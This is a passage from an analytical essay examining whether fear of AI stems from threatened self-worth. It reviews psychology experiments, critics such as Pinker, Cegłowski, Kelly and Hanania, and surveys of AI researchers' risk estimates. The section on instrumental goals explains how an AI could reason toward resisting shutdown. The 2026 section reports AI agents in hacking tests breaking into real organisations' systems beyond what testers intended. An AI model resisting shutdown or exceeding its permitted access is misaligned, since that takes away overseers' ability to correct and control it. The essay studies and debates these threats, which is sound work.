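Fear and opposition appear in these experiments partly because the researchers asked about them. Researchers who instead asked what makes humans special found that people changed the basis on which they compared humans with machines.

Social identity theorists call this response "social creativity". A group that loses on one measure can keep its good opinion of itself by choosing another. A school that always loses at football might start to take pride in its orchestra. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, looked for this response after a computer program defeated a human Go champion. They first found that the defeat threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. In three further studies, they prompted some participants to compare humans with machines. These participants were more likely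 than others to see qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as ones in which humans are superior. In a fourth study, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened qualities placed more value on the alternative ones.

Santoro and Monin, then both at Stanford University, found a similar shift and called it the "AI effect". They listed twenty human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, while the other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. Simmons recounts that about 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who read the AI article rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than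 those who read about trees did. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

People did not downgrade the attributes they share with AI, although the two researchers had also predicted that they would. Those who had just read about clever machines considered logic no less essential to being human than those who had read about trees did, and they considered love and humour more essential.

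Denial was part of what first made the researchers curious. When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, they noticed that people talked mostly about what AI couldn't yet do, and Monin says people dismissed each new advance as "not real intelligence". Turing described the same reaction, but the researchers observed it in conversation, not in their experiments. The survey of 200 people that they used to check their list may also show a trace of denial. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty attributes, including doing computations, which a pocket calculator does better than any person. They may have taken "capable" to include understanding what the numbers mean. The survey can't show that they were defending themselves, because they hadn't been exposed to a threat beforehand.

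Finding new reasons to think humans are special should, if it works, make AI less threatening. Someone who decides that love matters more than logic has little reason to be upset by a machine that proves theorems. If fear of AI comes from threatened self-worth, people could respond this way instead of becoming afraid. It is an easy response because it doesn't require them to ignore the evidence about what machines can do.

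Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. They also point out that attributes once seen as distinctively human keep coming to be seen as shared with machines. Chatbots now tell jokes and display something that many users take for a personality, so human distinctiveness may become harder to defend. People could respond by placing more weight on qualities such as having a body or being mortal, or they might stop caring about the comparison, but an experiment from before 2023 can't show which.

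### Comparing oneself with a language model

Studies of generative AI, which produces text and images, come closer to testing the self-worth version because in some of them people answer questions about themselves rather than about humanity. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025), people saw creative work that they believed came from either generative AI or another person like themselves. Those who thought it came from AI were more confident in their own creativity. *Knock Knock. Who's There?* (2025), a Kellogg Insight article about the research, lists jokes, stories and art among the works that had this effect.

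People felt better about themselves after a machine did something clever, which seems to be the opposite of what the self-worth version predicts. The explanation is that people commonly believe AI to be less creative than humans, so comparing themselves with it is flattering. It doesn't follow that a machine they considered better would flatter them too. The comparison was also with a human peer, so the result may partly mean that other people's creativity is discouraging. Still, the result shows that a clever machine isn't automatically a threat to the self, and that its effect depends on what people think of it.

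*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) tested how a brief exposure to ChatGPT affects people's views of their own minds and of what is uniquely human. As the title indicates, the two effects differed, so a study that measures only one can't establish the other.

In *When AI Does the Work* (2026), researchers asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to evaluate slogans for a public health campaign. The slogans were identical, but some participants were told that an AI system had written them and others that a human professional had. Those told that AI had written them found the task less meaningful, and the label also affected how much effort participants were willing to contribute. This loss of meaning resembles Lederman's grief about discovery on a smaller, everyday scale.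 The study offers better evidence than most of the robot studies because its samples were representative and only the label changed, but finding a task less meaningful does not imply fear.

*AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when an AI agent shows social and emotional skills, people attribute a more humanlike mind to it and then judge actual humans, particularly employees, as somewhat less human. The effect weakened when the agent had capabilities that humans could not have, because people then contrasted it with humans instead of grouping them together. The main finding is unexpected under social identity theory, which would suggest that people defend the boundary between humans and machines when a machine seems too humanlike.

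### Hostility to other people, and making peace with the machine

People who feel threatened by machines sometimes direct their hostility at other people. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues, which found that people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. In one study, people who imagined a robot replacing them at work were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should be the first to lose their jobs. The threat here is mostly realistic, since it concerns who keeps a job. A poll asking these people about AI might have missed most of this hostility.

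At work, realistic threat and identity threat are hard to separate, because a job supplies identity as well as pay. Eva Selenko of Loughborough University and her colleagues reviewed the research on this in 2022. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Me, My Job, and AI*, they argue that the same technology can threaten or strengthen a worker's identity, depending on whether it supports existing tasks, replaces them or creates new ones, and on how it changes relations among colleagues. Live AI analysis of surgical video can help a surgeon finish sooner with better results, which may strengthen her identity as a surgeon, but that identity might well be threatened if the software took over the part of the operation she had trained for fifteen years to do.

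Selenko and her colleagues expect people to protect their work identity when technology threatens it, and to adapt and expand it when technology supports it. They think workers accept change more easily when it is gradual, they have a say in it and they have somewhere safe to learn. This is a framework based on other people's studies, not an experiment, so it can't show how common each response is. It does explain how two equally proud people could react in opposite ways. Yogeeswaran and colleagues mention researchers who welcomed a robot that could produce and analyse genomics data more efficiently than they could. The researchers thought it cost-effective and inevitable. Their standing as scientists presumably depended on their intelligence, but they did not seem to resent the robot, perhaps because it left them the more interesting questions.

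### Pride in humanity and pride in one's own mind

Most of these experiments concern a threat to humans as a group, whereas the self-worth version is about people's pride in their own cleverness.

Ferrari and colleagues tested a related idea, that androids disturb people by offending their pride in being human. If so, the proudest people should react most strongly. Students in the second study completed the Humanity Esteem Scale, which measures how highly people regard humanity, before seeing any robots. In an exploratory analysis, their scores made no difference to any of the results. With only 51 students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

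In their first study, participants with a university degree found the robots no more and no less damaging than participants without one. This is slight evidence against Turing's view that intellectuals would feel the threat more than others, since a degree is a very rough sign of being an intellectual. Grundke found that mind-reading robots seemed eerie to people regardless of their scores on the HEXACO, a standard personality inventory. The HEXACO covers broad traits such as conscientiousness and openness to experience, but does not measure what a person's self-worth rests on.

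These results compare people who saw different machines or who differ in general traits. None compares people whose self-worth depends on intelligence with people whose self-worth depends on something else, so the central link of the self-worth version remains untested. Testing it wouldn't be difficult, because psychologists already have questionnaires that measure how much a person's self-worth depends on academic competence. A researcher could give participants one of these a week early, to avoid priming them, then show them a film about a machine that outperforms humans and see whether it frightens high scorers more. The study would also need to measure knowledge of AI and ask about danger separately from identity. If high scorers were more frightened, and writing about family or faith beforehand, as in the third prediction, reduced their fear but not other people's, the self-worth version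 would have its first good experimental support.

The film shown to participants would have to be about something other than a robot in a suit. People's reactions to robots depend heavily on faces and bodies, which a language model lacks, and those reactions may not last. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which 24 people met a Geminoid android in person, and 45 of their 70 comments included some positive feeling. Yogeeswaran and colleagues likewise note that people can get used to an android's appearance after a few interactions. Hundreds of millions of people have already interacted with chatbots far more often than that. A robot that plays good tennis and chess, even one that ignores commands, is also very different from the machine feared by people who worry about extinction, which would be better than humans at nearly everything, including achieving its goals. A participant could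 be disturbed by either the android or the superintelligence without being disturbed by the other.

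## The charge that worriers overrate intelligence or project their own ambition

A person can expect a superintelligence to be deadly without feeling diminished by it. Many critics therefore accuse worriers of overrating intelligence or projecting their own ambition, rather than of wounded pride. Both charges explain the belief directly, without the doubtful assumption that hurt pride leads people to predict extinction. But each charge combines a claim about machines with a claim about people, and evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other.

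### The overrating argument in full

Critics rarely spell out the whole overrating argument. Assembled from several of them, it goes like this:

1. A superintelligence could wipe out humanity only if intelligence alone could get it almost anything it aimed at.
2. Intelligence alone can't do that, because power also takes bodies, tools, experiments and other people's cooperation.
3. A superintelligence therefore couldn't wipe out humanity, or would find it very hard.
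4. Clever people believe otherwise because cleverness has served them well and they overestimate it.

The argument against extinction is complete at step 3. Step 4 can explain why people were mistaken only after someone has shown that they were. Using it to dismiss the forecast would be the genetic fallacy, rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Step 1 is also too demanding, because a superintelligence wouldn't need to be able to do everything, only enough to defeat people who were trying to stop it.

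Venkatesh Rao's *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021) relies mostly on step 4. Rao compares the worriers to a man who is good at drawing 2x2s, the four-box diagrams that consultants like, and who fears that somebody will discover a 2x2 that destroys the world. He says that intelligence, strength, cunning and beauty tempt people into such conceits, though most talents don't. He also suggests that the people a civilisation happens to reward will imagine a godlike version of themselves and worry that something else will get there first.

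That idea is ingenious, and it implies that a society run by warriors should fear a super-warrior. Rao doesn't look for such a society. He says that the firmest believers in human-level AI also think they are the smartest people around, but he offers no figures. He cites the sad or unimpressive lives of people with record IQs as a sign that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. But people famous for a test score are an unrepresentative sample, because anyone with the same score and a Nobel prize would be famous for the prize.

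### Cats, emus and castaways

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, makes both kinds of argument and keeps them separate. In a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he imagines people in funny robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO is on its way. A listener can take the inside view and examine their arguments, or she can take the outside view and conclude from the robes and the remote compound that they are a cult, even if she can't find a flaw in what they say.

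Cegłowski's best-known inside arguments are about animals. He says that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not get his cat into a carrier if the cat didn't want to go. He expects the objection that this is unfair to a disabled man, and answers that an AI on a server would have no body and would also have to talk people into things. Einstein could have used force, he says, but his intelligence would not have helped, and the cat might have resisted successfully. He also cites the Australian soldiers who set out to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed when the birds scattered.

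In these examples an animal gets the better of a person on a particular day, but in the long run people decide where cats live and whether they breed. Hawking presumably had someone who could put the cat in the carrier for him. He is also an awkward example because few people can have known better how little a mind can do without help, and he was still one of the most prominent people to warn about superintelligence.

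Cegłowski makes a better argument with his examples of castaways. In the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, a brilliant professor can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never builds a boat. He adds that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. He concludes that much of what we call intelligence belongs to a civilisation rather than to any one mind.

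If he is right, much depends on whether the AI is cut off, as it would be on the island. A system with an internet connection is not. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replies to a similar objection that a superintelligence would need no robot body, because it could act through any electronic device or process within reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites. But this doesn't explain how the AI would gain control of them. Cegłowski's point that it would have to persuade people therefore still partly holds. How far it holds depends on how persuasive such a system could be and how much of the world runs on software that it could break into.

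In a May 2026 essay, Dwarkesh argues that power comes from authority and trust. He accepts that an AI could seek power, but doubts that training systems to be good at tasks such as coding makes them much better at getting it. One of his examples is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, and they helped it build an empire. Dwarkesh therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink humanity.

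Trevithick's example can also support the opposite conclusion. Anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and a reader of the essay objected that thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could cooperate in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. Such a group would resemble industrial Britain more than one poor inventor. The copies might not cooperate, but the misfortunes of individual geniuses are weak evidence either way.

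### What extra intelligence buys

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects "thinkism", his name for the idea that progress is held back mainly by a lack of thinking. In his 2017 Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he points out that nobody can cure ageing just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them. Someone has to run experiments, and cells take months or years to respond. He adds that even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

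Waiting for experiments can limit the gains from faster thinking. Suppose that half the time needed to develop a drug is spent thinking and half waiting for cells and patients to respond. Infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the maximum gain is tenfold, and in general the limit is one divided by the share of time spent waiting. But better thinking can also shorten the waiting, since a good scientist picks experiments that a bad one would reach only after ten failures. The limit also applies to discovering new things, whereas an AI that used existing weapons or software flaws might have few experiments to wait for.

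Kelly also denies that intelligence is a single quantity. He thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human could do. But a machine could be dangerous if it were better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, even if it were worse at other things. Kelly himself thinks some kind of runaway AI is a remote possibility that deserves some thought, and he agrees with people who want to give AI values that match ours. He disagrees with them mainly about how likely the threat is and how much it should guide policy.

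The political commentator Richard Hanania suspects, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help. Once someone understands that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer doesn't help. For the hard ones, Hanania isn't sure that a person with an IQ of 160 would have much better ideas than one with an IQ of 120 about how America could bring democracy to China, and he says no human level of intelligence would be enough to persuade Xi Jinping to resign and play American football for the Kansas City Chiefs. He suspects we overlook such problems because we are obsessed with the narrow range of things that some people can do and others can't.

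Hanania criticizes a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a company builds a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible and it kills everyone for their atoms. Hanania argues that such a machine would need a good model of human society to plan a takeover. A chess program can practise against itself because simulated chess has the same rules as real chess, but a simulation of society may differ from the real one, and the machine could test it only by acting. Complexity also grows faster than the number of people, since three people form 3 pairs and six form 15. If the machine improvised instead, he says, it would have to fool some engineers, then control a company, and then a state. Each step would be harder than the last, and people would have more time to respond.

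This is the most useful version of the overrating argument because its conditions are explicit. Taking control from humanity must be too hard for any intelligence, or hard enough that someone stops the machine before it succeeds. Hanania's examples don't establish either condition. They compare people with other people, and a gap of 40 IQ points may be a poor guide to a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees, which gave humans control over whether chimpanzees survive. The examples are also mostly about persuading politicians. One of his readers objected that a machine could make scientific discoveries and take over by brute force, for instance with an engineered disease. Hanania calls himself a complete novice on AI and says he has low confidence in the essay.

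### Why clever people might get this wrong

The psychological half of the charge has much less support. Kelly makes it in a single parenthetical sentence, remarking that faith in thinking is common among "guys who like to think". In an exchange with Hanania quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker calls the worriers' way of reasoning an "occupational hazard" of a community that distinguishes itself by raw brainpower.

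Pinker's complaint here is mainly that worriers trust their own intelligence too much, rather than that they overrate it in machines. He says that they build long chains of abstract reasoning and that their ignorance multiplies with every link. Uncertainty can compound in this way. If an argument needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 33% chance, and with ten steps it has 11%. But the multiplication works only when the conclusion needs every step. If disaster could come about in several ways, each additional way makes it more likely. Even a 33% chance of extinction would still be worrying.

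Worriers may also overrate intelligence for reasons other than vanity. Hanania suggested to Pinker that arguments about the g factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from scores on different mental tests, had primed people to imagine one scale running from animals through humans to machines. Other critics blame schools, which reward abstract thinking and may leave their best pupils convinced that such thinking determines what happens in the world.

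All of these are guesses, and Pinker, Kelly and Rao also think for a living. If cleverness made people overrate intelligence, it should have affected them too. A researcher could ask people how much they think intelligence achieves in business, war or politics, then compare their answers with their own test scores and with actual outcomes. The study could then check whether those who overestimate its effect give higher odds of extinction.

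In Hanania's case, the argument caused the fear. He says that when he first read Bostrom and others around 2017, he found their arguments plausible, and then "a deep feeling of dread" came over him that lasted perhaps a few weeks. He was more confident that the arguments were right because so many smart people agreed with Bostrom. If esteem for intelligence played a part, it was esteem for other people's intelligence.

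Cegłowski asks whether the worriers' arguments are correct or whether very smart people are vulnerable to a kind of religious conversion. He says the belief includes an all-powerful being, an apocalypse, several routes to immortality and an urgent need for donations. It is fair to examine the AI safety community's culture in this way. But judging a belief by the people who hold it works best when their arguments are hard to check, and rejecting groups because they resemble cults would have meant dismissing plenty of odd little groups that turned out to be right.

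### Alpha males, shadows and strawberries

Critics who allege projection focus on the machine's motives rather than its abilities. They argue that people who forecast a takeover assume a superintelligence would want to dominate. These critics say intelligence doesn't require that desire, so the forecasters must be attributing their own to the machine.

The best-known version of this charge is Pinker's 2015 claim that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He found it telling that few technology prophets imagine an AI that develops "along female lines" and solves problems with no wish to dominate anyone. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a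 taste for dominating rivals because natural selection, which is competitive, produced both. He sees no reason to expect the same combination in AI, because engineers build it by a different process.

Cegłowski compares the worriers to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who shine flashlights in their tent and mistake their own shadows for a monster outside. He also thinks that the AI they imagine influences how they behave. Bostrom lists six things that an AI would have to master to take over the world, including strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, and Cegłowski thinks that believers in Silicon Valley have adopted them as a personal checklist, which he calls "AI cosplay". His favourite example is Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator at the time. If people become more ruthless by imagining a ruthless AI, that added ruthlessness can't be what made them imagine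 it, though Cegłowski believes there is a feedback loop between the two.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), blames capitalism rather than masculinity. He begins with Elon Musk's example of the danger, an AI whose only task is to pick strawberries. Chiang argues that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expect an AI to stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". In a reply on Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander points out that this is psychological projection, although Chiang doesn't use the word.

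Chiang's comparison also undermines the charge. In *Ted Chiang on the similarities between “civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies”*, *kottke.org* quotes him as saying that we already have machines that lack remorse and insight, and that "we just call them corporations". If he is right that a company can do enormous damage while its employees are mostly decent people pursuing a target, then systems that pursue a goal without regard for anyone already exist, and are not just a fantasy billionaires have made up about themselves. His comparison would then be a good reason to worry about building a more capable one.

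The researcher Kate Crawford made a milder suggestion in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016). Her main concern was that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the racism and sexism already present in AI systems. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, and that the biggest threat to such men may be an AI that takes over as "apex predator". She suggests that people who face few ordinary threats have time to worry about extraordinary ones, but she doesn't accuse these men of projecting. Her suggestion would explain what they choose to talk about even if the danger is real. It wouldn't explain worry about AI in general, which women in American surveys tend to report more often than men.

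Nobody in this argument measured anyone's ambition. Musk and Gates are ambitious and worried, but the claim can be true only if ambitious people worry more than others who know as much about AI, and many ambitious people in Silicon Valley dismiss the danger.

### Seeking power without wanting it

Torres objects that writers on AI safety constantly warn one another not to attribute human traits to AI, and that none of the serious ones fears an "evil" machine. The second claim is too sweeping, and people who warn against a mistake can still make it. But the standard argument for AI risk doesn't depend on a machine enjoying power. Hanania, though a sceptic, fairly describes the argument as being that a superintelligence will find it useful to control resources and keep people from turning it off, whatever it wants. Specialists call these instrumental goals because they are means to almost any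 end.

Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it can prevent the shutdown without otherwise hurting its chances, they rise to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to make paperclips or to cure cancer, and it doesn't depend on the system liking power. Extra money or computing power usually raises the chance of success too.

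This calculation assumes that the system can plan ahead, understands that it could be switched off, has some way of preventing that, and cares more about the result than about leaving people in charge. The calculation would change if designers could reliably make the system value their right to switch it off, and much of the real disagreement is about whether they can.

Pinker also argues that scenarios in which an AI follows an order too literally are self-refuting. He says they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rearrange atoms but too stupid to understand what people meant. He is right that a superintelligence would probably understand, but it could understand our wishes without sharing them, as a con artist does with his victim's. Pinker's own distinction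 between being smart and wanting something supports this, since a machine whose goals come from outside its intelligence could be brilliant and still have goals that are bad for us.

Cegłowski rejects that distinction. He thinks that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine able to discuss Shakespeare would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to turn people into them. As an example of intelligence without ambition, he gives the smartest person he knew, a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft. Both critics doubt the paperclip story, but for incompatible reasons.

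Torres uses ants to explain how harm can come without hostility. Builders with bulldozers destroy ant colonies to make room for houses, though they have nothing against ants. The comparison answers the charge of projection well, but it assumes that a superintelligence would be to us what we are to ants, which Cegłowski, Kelly and Hanania dispute. Someone who thinks that intelligence achieves little can accept the whole argument about instrumental goals and still not worry about AI.

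### How the arguments look in 2026

Predictions about what AI could not do have held up worst. In 2019 Pinker described AI systems as idiot savants, confined to narrow problems in which "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". Language models now write software and prove theorems. Kelly expected an all-purpose mind to do many things but none of them very well, whereas one model can now translate, program and argue better than most of the specialised systems of his day. His point about colliders and slow-growing cells has held up much better. Cegłowski's remark that AI was succeeding because researchers trained fairly simple networks on massive amounts of data has also held up, though he saw this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would come.

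Pinker also wrote that no AI program had made a move toward taking over the lab. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The OpenAI case involved hundreds of agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated that case and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

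The agents in these incidents went far beyond what the testers intended because that seemed to help with their task. They weren't trying to take over a lab, and their behavior doesn't look like alpha-male psychology. They worked through networks and in large numbers, much as people who worry about AI had said such systems could. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an AI can do harm in pursuit of a goal without any ambition, and that people who expected this weren't merely describing themselves.

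They are weaker evidence about instrumental goals in general. The testers had asked the agents to hack, so the agents didn't discover on their own that breaking into computers is useful, and a critic could reasonably blame careless testing. Such carelessness would not have surprised Cegłowski, who argued in 2016 that people who can't even build a secure webcam had no hope of building a safe superintelligence. He offered this as a reason for scepticism, but it is at least as good a reason for alarm.

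The incidents also leave Hanania's question open. Breaking into a computer system is an early step towards the kind of power he had in mind, and hacking suits an AI unusually well because it requires no body or laboratory and often nobody's cooperation. OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible only after the attack, and then moved to contain them. No test has shown whether a far more capable system could keep what it had taken once people tried to take it back.

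## What AI researchers worry about

Critics who say that clever people overrate intelligence or project their own ambition have mostly guessed at what those people fear, though it is easier to ask them. AI researchers are an obvious group to ask, because they think for a living and know more than most people about the machines that might think better than they do. If the self-worth version is true of them, they should worry more than other people (the fourth prediction), and at least some of their stated worries should be about status, skill or meaning (the fifth).

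Most of the evidence comes from two survey projects. A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers to name their greatest worry about AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has repeatedly asked researchers how likely AI is to end in disaster. The UCL survey seems to show that researchers don't fear extinction, while the AI Impacts surveys seem to show that they do.

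### Worries in researchers' own words

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, expected AI researchers and the public to hold markedly different opinions. They asked more than 4,000 researchers in universities, companies and governments in more than 90 countries, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team abandoned automated methods and sorted the answers by hand. Karanam spent the summer of 2025 reading them, so the researchers had answered before the hacking incidents of 2026.

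The team used about fifty categories. These are some of them, with their shares of 3,718 answers:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Deskilling | 2.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
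| Loss of human creativity | 1.0% |
| AI progress slowing down | 1.0% |

The shares in the full list add up to about 137%, so some answers must count in more than one category. Adding the shares of several categories therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of people who named at least one of them.

Three of the categories concern human worth or skill. Deskilling means losing skills and critical thinking by relying on AI, the creativity category includes the devaluing of human creativity, and disempowerment covers the loss of "human agency or meaning". Together they account for at most 4.3% of answers, or about 160 people. Even that figure overstates how many worry about self-worth. The sample answer for deskilling is about a bad habit, since the respondent worries they might "become lazy" by asking AI to do things. The sample answer for disempowerment is about humans losing power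 as AI systems grow more capable, which is closer to a worry about existential risk than about self-worth.

Some answers in the jobs category may reflect injured pride, but the sample answer is a prediction of massive unemployment among white-collar workers, with no mention of anyone's standing. The closest thing to a complaint about rank is in a small category on how AI research is organised (0.9%), where one researcher regrets that the leading edge of research is no longer in universities and seems to feel outclassed by companies rather than machines.

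This result counts against the fifth prediction, though the question didn't test it very hard. The team asked each researcher for only one worry, so the answers wouldn't show if someone's second-greatest worry was their own obsolescence. People may also be more willing to report worries about fraud or fake news than to admit vanity to a Centre for Responsible Innovation.

Karanam presents the 3% who named existential risk as a "clear corrective" to media hype. That count is narrow, because someone who worries about people losing control of advanced AI could fall under alignment and control (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) or disempowerment (1.0%). Including all of those answers would raise the share to at most 12%. Karanam acknowledges that more people worried about control than about extinction. By either count, most researchers named something else, and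 nearly a quarter of the answers were about how people use AI, whether maliciously, wrongly, too much or without thinking.

The researchers who worried most about public misunderstanding outnumbered those who named existential risk, as did those who worried most about hype. One respondent was troubled that people don't see that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". This could be the denial that Turing teased his colleagues about, or it could be an ordinary technical opinion, which plenty of people with no pride at stake have held.

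Misuse was still the main concern in a poll the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026, after the summer's incidents. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most of the 103 researchers saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. But 30.4% also thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The percentages are rough because the poll had so few respondents.

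Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned a larger panel of 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and found a similar order of concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 26.8% of the experts placed weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, followed by centralised power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The definition of catastrophe was broad and included any loss above $100 billion.

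### The odds researchers give

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in six leading outlets for AI research, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which a journal published in October 2025, describes the survey. Among other questions, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it about as severely and permanently.

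The median answer was 5%, but answers varied widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. When newspapers wrote that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, they presented this disagreement as a consensus.

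Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But about 68% thought that good outcomes from machines able to do every human task were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views.

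AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the same question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

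The mean rose by about two percentage points, which is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed than the doubling of the median. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of respondents change their answers.

Researchers' expectations about timing changed more. In 2016 they thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2023 that date had moved to 2047, and by the end of 2024 to 2042. Respondents disagreed about what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

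### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL and 2023 surveys measured different things, so the result of one can't be used to refute the other. In the UCL survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, while the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the probability of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%.

Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. Ninety-seven worry most about AI-generated propaganda, which they believe is already distorting elections, and the other three worry most about extinction. A survey of their greatest worries would show only 3% naming extinction, even though all 100 think it has a 5% chance of happening.

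In a different group of one hundred researchers, three might think extinction is 90% likely and name it as their greatest worry, while the other ninety-seven think it is impossible. The survey of worries would still find 3%, but the median probability of extinction would be zero. The 3% alone therefore doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is.

The first hundred are still puzzling. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and propaganda would have to do enormous harm to be as bad. Marta would surely name extinction. Perhaps the ninety-seven don't rank their worries by expected deaths, since people tend to worry about things that are already happening and that they might do something about. Or perhaps many of them gave 5% without quite believing it.

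The 2024 survey shows this pattern in a single sample. Its respondents, whose median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% thought so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% thought so about powerful AI with badly set goals.

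The format of the question also affects the answers. Nearly half of the researchers in that survey thought that powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved serious concern, whereas 4.0% of those in the UCL survey named alignment and control first. Researchers rating concerns could mark any number of them as serious, but those in the UCL survey had to choose one, and most chose something more familiar.

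### Who replied, and what they took the question to mean

Many people distrust the AI Impacts figures. Scientific American ran an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When Katja Grace, who leads the survey, posted a summary of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), on a forum, a reader objected that only 15% of the people contacted had replied. The reader argued that the many AI researchers who aren't much concerned about the risks might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did.

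This is non-response bias, and it could be severe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that it isn't. Her invitation described the survey as being about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The group offered payment and sent many reminders to give people a reason to reply even if the subject didn't interest them. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so very few can have quit when they reached the topic of extinction. She also says that a response rate of 15% is not unusual for a survey sent to this many people.

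Her best argument rests on respondents who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, and only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to have filled in a long survey out of passion for it, so a higher response rate among worried enthusiasts can't explain the median.

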